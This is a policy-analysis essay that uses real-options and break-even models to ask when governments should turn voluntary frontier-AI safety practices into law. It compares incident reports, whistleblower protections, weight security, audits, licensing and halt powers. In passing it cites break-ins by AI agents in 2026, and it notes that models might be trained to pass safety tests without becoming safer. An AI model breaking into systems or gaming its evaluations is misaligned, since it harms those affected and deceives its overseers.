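| California and New York | Frontier AI laws signed in 2025 |

China and the EU both regulated early and chose very different rules. Callander and Harstad's model predicts that kind of divergence, but a simpler explanation is that China was largely concerned with what chatbots tell the public, and the EU with product safety and fundamental rights.

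Britain is the clearest case of one government waiting for another. In July 2024 it promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. That suggests they feared losing investment or favour in Washington, not that they wanted to see how another country's law worked.

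New York clearly copied California's definition of a critical safety incident before California had published any summary of incidents, so no one yet knew whether the definition worked. The computing threshold in both laws had already appeared in the 2023 federal order. Copying can still be sensible, because it gives companies only one set of definitions to follow.

It is too early for governments to have learned much from the results of each other's rules. The EU began enforcing its frontier duties only in August 2026. Australia changed its plans because of a breach of its own Medicare portal, not because of how another country's law performed. It would be better evidence of learning if a government dropped a duty after it failed elsewhere, or adopted one after foreign reports exposed a danger its own officials had missed.

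### Federal override of state law

In the United States, Congress could end the states' experiments by overriding their laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

A federal override would spare companies from following many different state laws, and it could extend a good state rule to the whole country. In Callander and Harstad's model, the prospect of a common policy can encourage experiments because each district hopes to supply it. That incentive depends on the central government choosing among the districts' policies. A federal law that banned state rules and put nothing in their place would not create that incentive, and it would also cut off the reports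 that could inform a later decision.

The possibility of a federal override gives states a reason to hurry only if Congress would spare existing laws or use them as a model. In the worked example, a 10 per cent chance that a later rule will fail is a reason to adopt one now. But a federal law that voided every state rule would void the early ones too, after companies had already paid to comply with them.

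### What talks between rivals could change

No court or legislature can decide when both the United States and China regulate, so talks between the two governments have to work through their incentives. If each country would race even if the other paused, talks alone will change little. They could matter a great deal if each would pause as long as it trusted the other to do so.

Trust would probably require inspections, for instance of data centres. Tan expects inspections to ease the pressure early in a race, because a country that can see its rival is years away has time for safety research. Near the end they could add to the pressure, because the country that is behind would see that it was about to lose and might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the benefits. The two governments would have to negotiate that agreement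 early, while neither knew which would be ahead.

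## Can the models' inputs be estimated for frontier AI?

The numbers in the worked example are invented. To use the model, a legislature would need real estimates of how likely and how large the harm is, how much of the risk falls within the waiting period, what the rule costs and how fast evidence arrives. Published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more, and the other inputs are even less certain.

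### Probability and size of the harm

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that the researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 per cent. Forecasters with strong records gave much lower estimates in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median was 0.38 per cent by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts who took part. None of these groups has a record of predicting extinctions, so we can't tell which to trust.

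Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes a risk of 1 per cent over the next decade or so. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He then asks what share of GDP, s, a country should spend on reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

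Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With his cautious figures of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the right side is 1.8 per cent. His full model gives 15.8 per cent of GDP in its baseline case, even though it includes no value for future generations.

The effectiveness figure is the weakest of the three, because nobody has observed how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction. If the figure were a tenth as large, the 1.8 per cent would fall to 0.18 per cent. The model also has only one period of spending before the danger arrives, so it can show how much to spend but not whether to wait.

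People who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether to accept it. In slides on whether to develop AI, Jones (2025) weighs growth of 10 per cent a year against a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. If people's relative risk aversion is 1, they should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If it is 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2 per cent or less, because richer people gain little from extra consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept about 25 per cent.

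### The hazard during the wait

Survey respondents usually estimate the total risk over a long or unspecified period, but the timing decision depends on the risk during the wait. In the worked example, the total chance of harm is 7 per cent, of which only 1 percentage point falls within the wait.

An estimate of the total risk over several years is a poor guide to the risk in any one of them. If a 1 per cent risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. If it doubles every year instead, it is only about 0.001 per cent in the first year and 0.5 per cent in the last. Two experts who give the same answer to a survey could therefore disagree a hundredfold about the risk this year. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that some harm is already possible, but they don't show how often such a break-in would lead to a catastrophe.

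### Capability growth and the useful wait

Researchers can measure how fast AI improves more easily than how dangerous it is. According to Jones (2025), in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, more computing power and better algorithms together produce about a tenfold increase each year. OpenAI's o1 model scored 78 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions, and its o3 model scored 87.7 per cent a few months later, in late 2024. PhD students in the relevant fields score about 70 per cent. The tenfold figure describes what goes into a model rather than what it can do, and a test capped at 100 per cent soon stops registering progress.

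Fast growth shortens the useful wait if the hazard grows with capability. Suppose that, in the worked example, evidence that settles the question arrives at a rate ℓ per year, and that h is the yearly hazard if the technology is dangerous. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

ℓ(1 − p)K > phD

With an ℓ of 0.5, the left side is 4 and the right side is 100h, so the legislature should adopt the rule once h reaches 4 per cent a year. If h is 1 per cent today and doubles every year, that takes two years. If h grows tenfold a year, it takes about seven months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

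The seven-month figure is an illustration, because nobody has shown that danger grows in proportion to computing power. Learning might also speed up, for instance if AI systems helped with safety research, and if ℓ grew as fast as h, the useful wait would have no such limit. But some evidence takes a fixed time to gather. By the end of a one-year study of a model's effects, developers may be using ten times as much effective computing power, and the study's results may not apply to their newest models.

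There is no standard measure of ℓ. One rough indicator would be whether experts' estimates of the risk move closer together from year to year. Estimates could converge because of fashion as well as evidence, so researchers would also need to ask why the experts had changed them.

### Compliance costs

Official estimates for frontier AI laws mostly cover what governments will spend, whereas K in the models is the cost companies cannot recover. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The commission's work would include evaluating proposed expansions of AI capability and certifying independent evaluators, and companies would generally pay for it through fees, assessments and penalties. The office added that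 companies might change their research or investment in response, but called the effect on tax revenue uncertain.

A fiscal analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature describes some of the state's costs, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, as "unknown but potentially significant". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the requirements of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "not onerous", partly because they covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Companies that spend that much could probably afford to comply, but the committee's reasoning doesn't provide an estimate of what compliance would cost.

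Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a study for the British government, used a broader measure, the AI revenue the country would lose because of regulation. It estimated that adapting the existing rules for each sector would reduce revenue by less than creating a central AI regulator would. But it assessed harms and benefits to consumers only qualitatively, so its figures can't show which option is better overall. Lost revenue also differs from sunk cost, because some of it may return if the rules are repealed.

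K could be estimated better. Developers know how much evaluators, security and delayed releases cost them, and a legislature could require them to report these costs separately, along with what they would have spent without the law. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate the costs, but auditors can check payroll records far more easily than they can check an estimated probability of catastrophe.

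### Sugar beet and offshore oil

Economists have applied real options to genetically modified crops, an earlier technology with uncertain and possibly permanent effects. The EU in effect stopped approving these crops in 1998. *Biodiversity Versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2002; journal version 2004) examines whether this was right for sugar beet that tolerates weedkillers. Farmers could control weeds more cheaply with this beet, but its genes might spread to wild relatives.

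They couldn't put a value on that harm, so they calculated how large it could be before the EU should keep the ban. If W is the reversible gain from growing the crop and R is the permanent benefit of using less pesticide, the largest tolerable permanent harm is

I\* = R + W/m

where m is the same kind of multiple as γ/(γ − 1) in Pindyck's model. They estimated m from yearly changes in the profitability of sugar beet between 1973 and 1995. It ranged from 1.25 to 3.69 across member states, with lower values in the main growing regions.

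| Result for the EU | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly gain forgone under the ban | €169 million |
| Largest tolerable permanent harm per year | €103 million |
| The same, per hectare of modified beet | €121 |
| The same, per household | About €1 |

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the acceptable limit on permanent harm would have been at least €169 million a year. The ban was therefore justified if the average household valued the possible harm at €1 a year or more.

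That is an easier question than estimating the harm from scratch, but it didn't settle the argument. Demont and colleagues doubted that households would accept the loss of biodiversity for less than €1. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005) reports the same range of €50 to €212 per hectare across member states, but doubts that the environmental cost would exceed the threshold. The method also relied on more than 20 years of data on the profitability of weed control in an established crop. Frontier AI has no comparable record from which to estimate m.

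An environmental group has asked the American courts to make such calculations compulsory. It sued over the Department of the Interior's plan for up to 15 sales of offshore drilling leases between 2012 and 2017, partly because the department had not put a number on the value of waiting. Livermore (2013), a legal scholar who also argued the group's case, had written that officials often treat drilling as a now-or-never choice and so mishandle the option to delay.

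In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit accepted that delaying drilling has "a tangible present economic benefit", because drilling may become safer and people learn more about its damage. But it ruled that the Interior Department did not have to quantify this benefit. The department had discussed it in words and put off leasing in two Arctic areas to gather more information. Calculating it would have meant forecasting several technologies at once, and the court cited Livermore's own article on how much data that would take.

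The D.C. Circuit called its ruling narrow and suggested that ignoring the method might be irrational once its use was well established. Livermore later wrote in The Conversation's *Offshore drilling* that the court had rejected the "now-or-never fallacy". The Hill's *Arctic offshore leasing put on ice* says the ruling may have influenced a later shift away from Arctic leasing, but low oil prices gave the department another reason. The article comes from members of an institute that represented the group.

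Official guidance leaves agencies similar freedom. Under the White House budget office's 2003 *Circular A-4*, agencies should count the value of the option to delay as a cost of acting immediately, but they should also analyse the harm that delay would do. The 2023 draft recommended real options only in "some situations". An agency writing an AI rule could therefore satisfy such guidance by explaining in words what it expected to learn by waiting and what might go wrong meanwhile.

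### Break-even analysis

Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, think standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI regulation because the costs and benefits of regulating are so uncertain. One alternative they consider is break-even analysis, in which analysts start with the cost of a rule and calculate how much harm it would have to prevent to justify that cost.

Suppose a rule has a sunk cost of $5 billion and the catastrophe it guards against would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion. Compared with never having a rule, this one breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 over the time it is in force.

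Whether to adopt the rule this year or next is a separate calculation. If there is a 20 per cent chance of learning within a year that the rule is unnecessary, waiting saves an expected $1 billion. Adopting now is better if the rule would lower the probability of a catastrophe this year by more than 1 in 10,000. All these figures are assumptions, but they give both sides a specific claim to dispute. Someone who puts this year's risk at 1 in 50,000 should wait, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should adopt the rule now if it would remove more than a tenth of that risk.

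Gibson and Tang recommend revisable rules, which have a lower sunk cost and therefore a lower break-even point. They also favour the precautionary principle, which is a guide when nobody can say whether the risk is above or below that point. Flexibility and caution can conflict, since a strict early rule that requires expensive buildings is cautious about the harm but hard to reverse.

Break-even analysis becomes less useful as the assumed harm grows. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, the yearly risk reduction a rule needs to break even falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3.4 million. Almost any rule that might help would pass, and nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from none.

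### When nobody knows the probabilities

A deeper objection is that any single probability of an AI catastrophe is made up. Nobody has seen such an event, so there are no frequencies to count. People also tend to imagine future disasters that resemble past ones, so they may overlook the most important possibilities.

Some economists therefore give the decision-maker a set of probabilities instead of one, a situation they call ambiguity. Under a well-known rule from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the decision-maker judges each course of action by the probability in the set that makes it look worst, then picks the one with the best worst case.

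This can greatly change the date of adoption. In Pindyck's example, harm is $20 a ton, its expected growth rate α is zero, and the government should wait until harm reaches $32. Suppose the government knows only that α lies between −2 and +2 per cent a year. Faster growth in harm is always worse for a society that is still polluting, so the government plans for the worst case, +2 per cent. The multiple γ/(γ − 1) rises from 2 to 3.4, but the ordinary threshold falls from $16 to $5.33 because the rule now prevents much more future harm. Their product, the harm at which the government should adopt the rule, falls from $32 to about $18. Harm is already $20, so the government should adopt the rule today.

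Ambiguity about the cost of the rule has the opposite effect:

| The worst case the government plans for | Adopt when harm reaches |
|---|---|
| None: it trusts its best estimates | $32 |
| Harm grows by 2 per cent a year | $18 |
| The rule costs 50 per cent more than expected | $48 |
| Both | $27 |

Not knowing the probabilities therefore doesn't favour either side until someone specifies which probabilities are unknown. The answer also depends on how wide the set of probabilities is. If the worst case for α were 1 per cent instead of 2, the threshold would be about $25 and the government should still wait at $20. Someone has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to include, because the rule doesn't determine this.

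### Fat tails

The size of the harm causes a similar problem. A distribution has a fat tail if very large losses, though rare, are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance of harm during the wait is still 1 per cent, as in the worked example, but the harm is at least 100 instead of always 500, and the chance that it exceeds any larger size x is 100/x. One harm in ten is then above 1,000, and one in a hundred is above 10,000.

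| Largest harm considered possible | Average harm, if one occurs | Expected harm during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 561 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 791 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,021 | 10.2 |

If the chance of learning the truth is 0.9, waiting saves an expected 7.2. The legislature should wait if the largest possible harm is 10,000 and act now if it is 100,000. Each further tenfold increase in that maximum adds another 2.3 to the expected harm, which is infinite if there is no upper limit. The legislature can't learn from experience which maximum is right, because only one harm in a hundred is large enough to affect the answer.

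Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009. Taken literally, it can both justify and reject the same rule. Any chance of preventing an infinite loss would justify a rule, whatever finite losses it imposed, but any chance of causing an infinite loss would make it unacceptable. A single AI rule might carry both chances, for example by slowing careful developers and leaving the lead to careless ones.

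A practical response is to cap the estimated loss. Jones does this by counting only people alive today and valuing each life at $10 million. The extinction of Americans would then be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. Including future generations would raise the cap by an amount that depends more on ethics than on evidence.

### Which unknowns matter most

The models can show which inputs would change the decision, even when nobody can supply their values. In the worked example with a q of 0.9, waiting costs 7.8 and adopting the rule now costs 10. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

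| Input | Value in the example | Adopt the rule now if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology is dangerous (p) | 0.2 | Above 0.26 |
| Chance of harm during the wait, if dangerous (a) | 0.05 | Above 0.072 |
| Size of the harm (D) | 500 | Above 720 |
| Sunk cost (K) | 10 | Below 6.9 |
| Chance of learning the truth (q) | 0.9 | Below 0.625 |
| Share of cost recovered on repeal (s) | 0 | Above 0.31 |
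| Chance that a later rule is blocked (e) | 0 | Above 0.08 |
| Chance of harm after the wait, if dangerous (b) | 0.3 | No value, while e is 0 |

Changing p, a or D by less than half reverses the decision, while published estimates of AI risk differ more than tenfold, so this kind of calculation can't give a reliable date. But a legislature doesn't need to know a and D separately, because only their product affects the choice. An expert who can't estimate how likely or how large a harm would be may still be able to judge whether next year's expected losses are closer to a million dollars or a billion.

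The last two rows suggest where research would help most. A better forecast of catastrophe by 2100 is of little use without an estimate of e. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of legal measure over three rounds in early 2025. They had limited hope for most of the measures and grew more sceptical with each round, and the researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The panel was small, and its doubts apply to passing a rule today as well as later. But in the example, any e above 8 per cent reverses the decision, so even a rough estimate could be enough.

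## Which voluntary safety practices do the models favour making law now?

Writers on AI policy have used option-value reasoning to argue for passing no new laws, for preparing to regulate, and for regulating before the evidence is available. They disagree largely because they assume different values for some inputs and leave out others.

### Waiting, preparing and precaution

Rinehart (2025) argues directly for waiting in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He starts from the "pacing problem", the gap between fast technology and slow law. He thinks a wide gap is often a reason to wait, because a regulator that has not yet acted still holds a real option. He adds that existing law covers more than people assume, counting over 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers over consumer protection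 and product recalls.

In the terms of the worked example, Rinehart assumes that waiting is informative (a high q), that a bad rule would be hard to correct (a low s), and that the government can still act later (an e near zero). He leaves out the chance of harm during the wait (a). For existential risks he writes that "detection is more important than prevention", but a warning prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time. Governments also struggle to detect what developers don't report, so his argument supports at least a law that requires developers to report.

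Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They think governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on expert staff, information and flexible legal powers. In their view, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would still be worth its cost to taxpayers. They are much more careful about harm to innovation.

They assume that information laws cost companies almost nothing and raise q, that heavy rules are hard to undo, and that preparation makes a later rule easier to adopt. Like Rinehart, they don't estimate a. They also set no adoption threshold, saying only that governments should regulate once the need becomes clear. In the worked example, where a is 0.05, waiting with a reporting duty costs 8.3 and adopting the rule now costs 10. If a were above 0.067, the legislature should adopt the rule now.

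The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the precautionary case in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the danger exists. They quote an ambassador for small island states who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" during the 1991 climate talks.

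This argument assumes a very large D and a low q, because the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. It leaves out K and s and doesn't establish that any particular rule would reduce the danger. Druzin and colleagues do ask that measures be cost-effective, meaning that a state should choose the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection. A state can use that test to choose between two rules that protect people equally well, but not to decide whether either is worth its cost or when to adopt it.

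The strongest form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must show that a system is safe before they sell it. Druzin and colleagues favour this for AI but concede that it lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

### The practices compared

The models' inputs differ so much between safety practices that one answer for all AI regulation makes little sense. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. Repealing any of these laws takes a similar number of votes, so "ease of repeal" reflects how much money already spent could not be recovered and who would fight to keep the law.

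| Practice | Sunk cost | Ease of repeal | Information gained | Harm prevented during the wait | Risk of fixing an immature method in law | Make it law now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Low: large developers already write one | Easy | Some: plans and summaries of tests | Depends on the company's own plan | Low: the company chooses the method | Yes |
| Report incidents | Low, though searching for them costs more | Easy | High for dangers that start small | Some, through faster repairs | Low, but a poor definition misses cases | Yes |
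| Protect whistleblowers | Very low: no equipment or tests | Easy | High if a company is hiding something | Some, if the warning comes in time | Very low | Yes |
| Secure model weights | High for buildings, low for procedures | Hard for buildings: the money is gone | Little | High: nobody can take back a stolen model | Moderate: attackers adapt | Procedures now, buildings in stages |
| Outside audits | Moderate: mostly yearly fees | Fairly easy, though auditors may object | High if auditors judge the plan itself | Little at first | Moderate: AI auditing is new | Yes, with a delayed start |
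| Fixed capability thresholds with required safeguards | Low until a model crosses one, then high | Hard once companies have built the safeguards | Some: companies must test | High if the threshold is right | High: tests and numbers date quickly | The duty now, with an agency setting the numbers |
| Licence before release | High: releases come later | Hard: licence holders may defend it | High: developers must produce evidence | High if the agency can recognise a dangerous model | High | Only if the present hazard is high or a later law is likely to fail |
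| Standby power to halt a model | Low until an agency uses it | Easy | None by itself | High if the agency acts in time | Low: no test in the law | Yes, with narrow limits |

### Frameworks, reports and whistleblowers

The practices in the first three rows cost little and produce information, so waiting to adopt them saves little. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York mostly require documents that companies were already publishing voluntarily. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed for the most advanced models would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

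Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have in effect set a national standard. A developer that already complies in California therefore pays little more to comply with the parts that Illinois copied, but the public also learns little more from them.

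Whistleblower protection differs more between the states. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law has none, while Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system. The company must update the employee who made the report every month and send summaries to its directors every quarter.

The most useful extension would protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. They think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, as American railway law already does for safety hazards. The main drawbacks would be some frivolous lawsuits and a risk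 that employees leak trade secrets.

### Securing model weights

The security rule in the earlier example is worth adopting now only if it prevents harm worth more than 5.8 during the wait. Theft of a model's weights also destroys the option to regulate later. Winter and Bullock note that a company with secure weights can delay a release if it discovers a dangerous capability, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government already has the weights. In the worked example, being unable to control the technology later means a loss of 27.2. If theft caused the same loss, lowering the chance of theft during the wait by about 21 percentage points would be enough to justify adopting the security rule now, even if the rule did nothing else.

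Cheap measures need to meet a much lower standard. If limits on who can copy the weights cost 2, and companies recover half of that on repeal, waiting would save an expected 0.72. Lowering the chance of theft by less than 3 percentage points would be enough to outweigh that saving. This supports requiring such procedures now and giving companies longer to build secure facilities.

The state laws make large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights but set no minimum level of protection. Winter and Bullock suggest that the federal government write detailed voluntary standards and make them a condition of grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity. The government could drop such a condition more easily than it could repeal a statute, but a developer that didn't want federal money could ignore it.

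### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains several protections against auditors who favour the developer. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that they stay on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

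The auditor's main task is to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer could therefore write a weak framework, follow it and pass. Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge whether the framework is adequate too.

The difference affects how much an audit is worth. Suppose that unaudited reports give the legislature a 70 per cent chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous, and that a thorough audit would raise this to 90 per cent. The audit would reduce the expected loss from waiting from 9.9 to 8.3, so it would be worth up to 1.6. An audit that only confirmed that the company had completed its paperwork might leave the chance at 70 per cent, and would then not help the legislature decide.

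Audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. This gives auditors almost 18 months from the signing of the law to prepare, and lets legislators change the requirement before companies have paid for an audit. The drawback is that the law requires no audits until then.

California has chosen to develop the auditing profession first. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and working groups will help identify safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

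Neither California law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, but the laws could make a later audit requirement cheaper and more reliable, which is what a legislature should want from waiting. California's approach would fail if only careful developers volunteered, because the state would learn little about the companies that concerned it most.

### Thresholds, licences and a power to halt

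A capability threshold requires a safeguard once a model has a specified dangerous ability. For example, if tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must add specified protections before releasing it. Winter and Bullock call such conditional rules "if-then commitments". Companies pay for the safeguard only when a model crosses the threshold, and no later vote can block the safeguard.

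Suppose that the legislature passes a law now under which the rule costing 10 takes effect next year unless tests show that the technology is safe. With the reporting duty and perfect tests, this costs 8.3, the same as waiting with no risk of a blocked vote. Imperfect tests raise the cost in two ways:

- Each percentage point of risk that the tests miss a danger that better evidence would have revealed adds about 0.25.
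- Each percentage point of risk that they raise a false alarm about a safe technology adds about 0.07.

A missed danger is 3.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the threshold for triggering the rule should be low. Even if the tests raise no false alarms, the conditional law is better than adopting the rule now only if they miss fewer than about 7 per cent of dangers. That standard is demanding for a young science, which is a reason to keep the details out of the statute.

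The $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how quickly a number can become outdated. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature, although this would have given companies less certainty. Earlier drafts gave an agency that power. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed amount to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them.

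A licensing law would stop developers from releasing any frontier model without permission. Suppose it costs 25, mostly through delays, and repeal recovers 40 per cent of that. With a 90 per cent chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous, the expected cost is 17.8 if the legislature adopts the law now and 12 if it waits. It should therefore wait unless a dangerous technology would have more than a 10.8 per cent chance of causing harm during the wait. The assumed chance is 5 per cent.

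The chance that a later law is blocked, e, could reverse this. The expected loss from waiting is 12 + 23e, so the legislature should license now if e is above about 25 per cent. Someone who expects Congress to remain deadlocked therefore has a reasonable case for licensing now.

A standby power to halt a dangerous model could address the same problem at lower cost. Waiting costs 21.2 if e is 40 per cent, but if an agency with that power lowers e to 5 per cent, waiting costs 13.2, which is less than the cost of licensing now.

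Critics of radical optionality say that a government given standby powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock admits he can't promise otherwise. He and Winter chose not to recommend broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them to concentrate power. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they say the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. In the numerical example, the standby power is worth 4.6 more than licensing now, so it is still the better choice if the expected harm from misuse is less than 4.6. A time limit on each halt, published reasons and quick court review would help keep the expected harm below that level.

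### When a voluntary practice lapses

If legislators wait because companies already follow a safety practice, the companies may drop it in the meantime. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

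The revision also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Anthropic paused some of its work later that year. But the revision removed the promise for the situation in which the racing models predict a company will find it hardest to keep. A law that bound every developer would weaken the competitive reason for dropping it. Winter and Bullock note that an industry group can write good standards but has no legal authority over a company that ignores them.

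A voluntary practice can also delay legislation. The White House (2023) called companies' voluntary safety commitments "an important bridge to government action", but three years later the federal government was still relying on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit models for review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. Nobody can enforce September's White House accord in court either, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

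But making an existing practice compulsory isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a practice costs 2 a year and prevents expected harm of 3. If companies would continue it anyway, a law adds neither cost nor protection. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they would stop, the law adds an expected cost of 0.6 and prevents expected harm of 0.9. If administering the law costs another 0.2, it is worth passing once the chance that they would stop is above 20 per cent.

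Companies are probably most likely to abandon a safeguard during a close race, when they have the least time to check new models. If the expected harm in those conditions is 6 instead of 3, a 5 per cent chance of a lapse is enough to justify the law.

### Does a law stop a practice from improving?

Because safety methods are still changing, codifying them could force companies to keep using old ones. How serious this problem is depends on what the law requires. Bullock describes management-based regulation, in which companies must take measures against a risk but have wide discretion over which ones. A duty to have and follow a framework leaves companies this discretion, unlike a duty to run a particular test.

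Suppose the best available test finds 60 per cent of dangerous models this year, and a new one will find 80 per cent next year. Four fifths of models come from careful companies, which always use the best test the law allows. The rest come from careless companies, which use a test that finds only 20 per cent if the law lets them. Dangerous models are equally common in both groups.

| Legal duty | Dangerous models found this year | Dangerous models found next year |
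|---|---|---|
| Run this year's best test and no other | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Follow your own framework | 52 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Follow your own framework, but never use a weaker test than this year's best | 60 per cent | 76 per cent |

The framework duty lets companies improve their tests, but it also lets careless companies choose weak ones. If fewer than two thirds of models came from careful companies, a fixed test would find more of the dangerous models than the duty would, even next year. A minimum standard does best in both years if an agency updates it before companies learn to train models to pass the test without making them safer.

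The Illinois law leaves the choice largely to companies. Under the Senate's version, a large developer defines its own capability thresholds and reviews its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause pledge under this version.

A legislature could let companies strengthen their frameworks immediately but require three months' notice before they weaken them, which would give regulators time to respond. However, companies may promise less to begin with if promises are hard to withdraw, and a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks already encourages vague ones. A legal minimum limits how weak or vague the frameworks can be.
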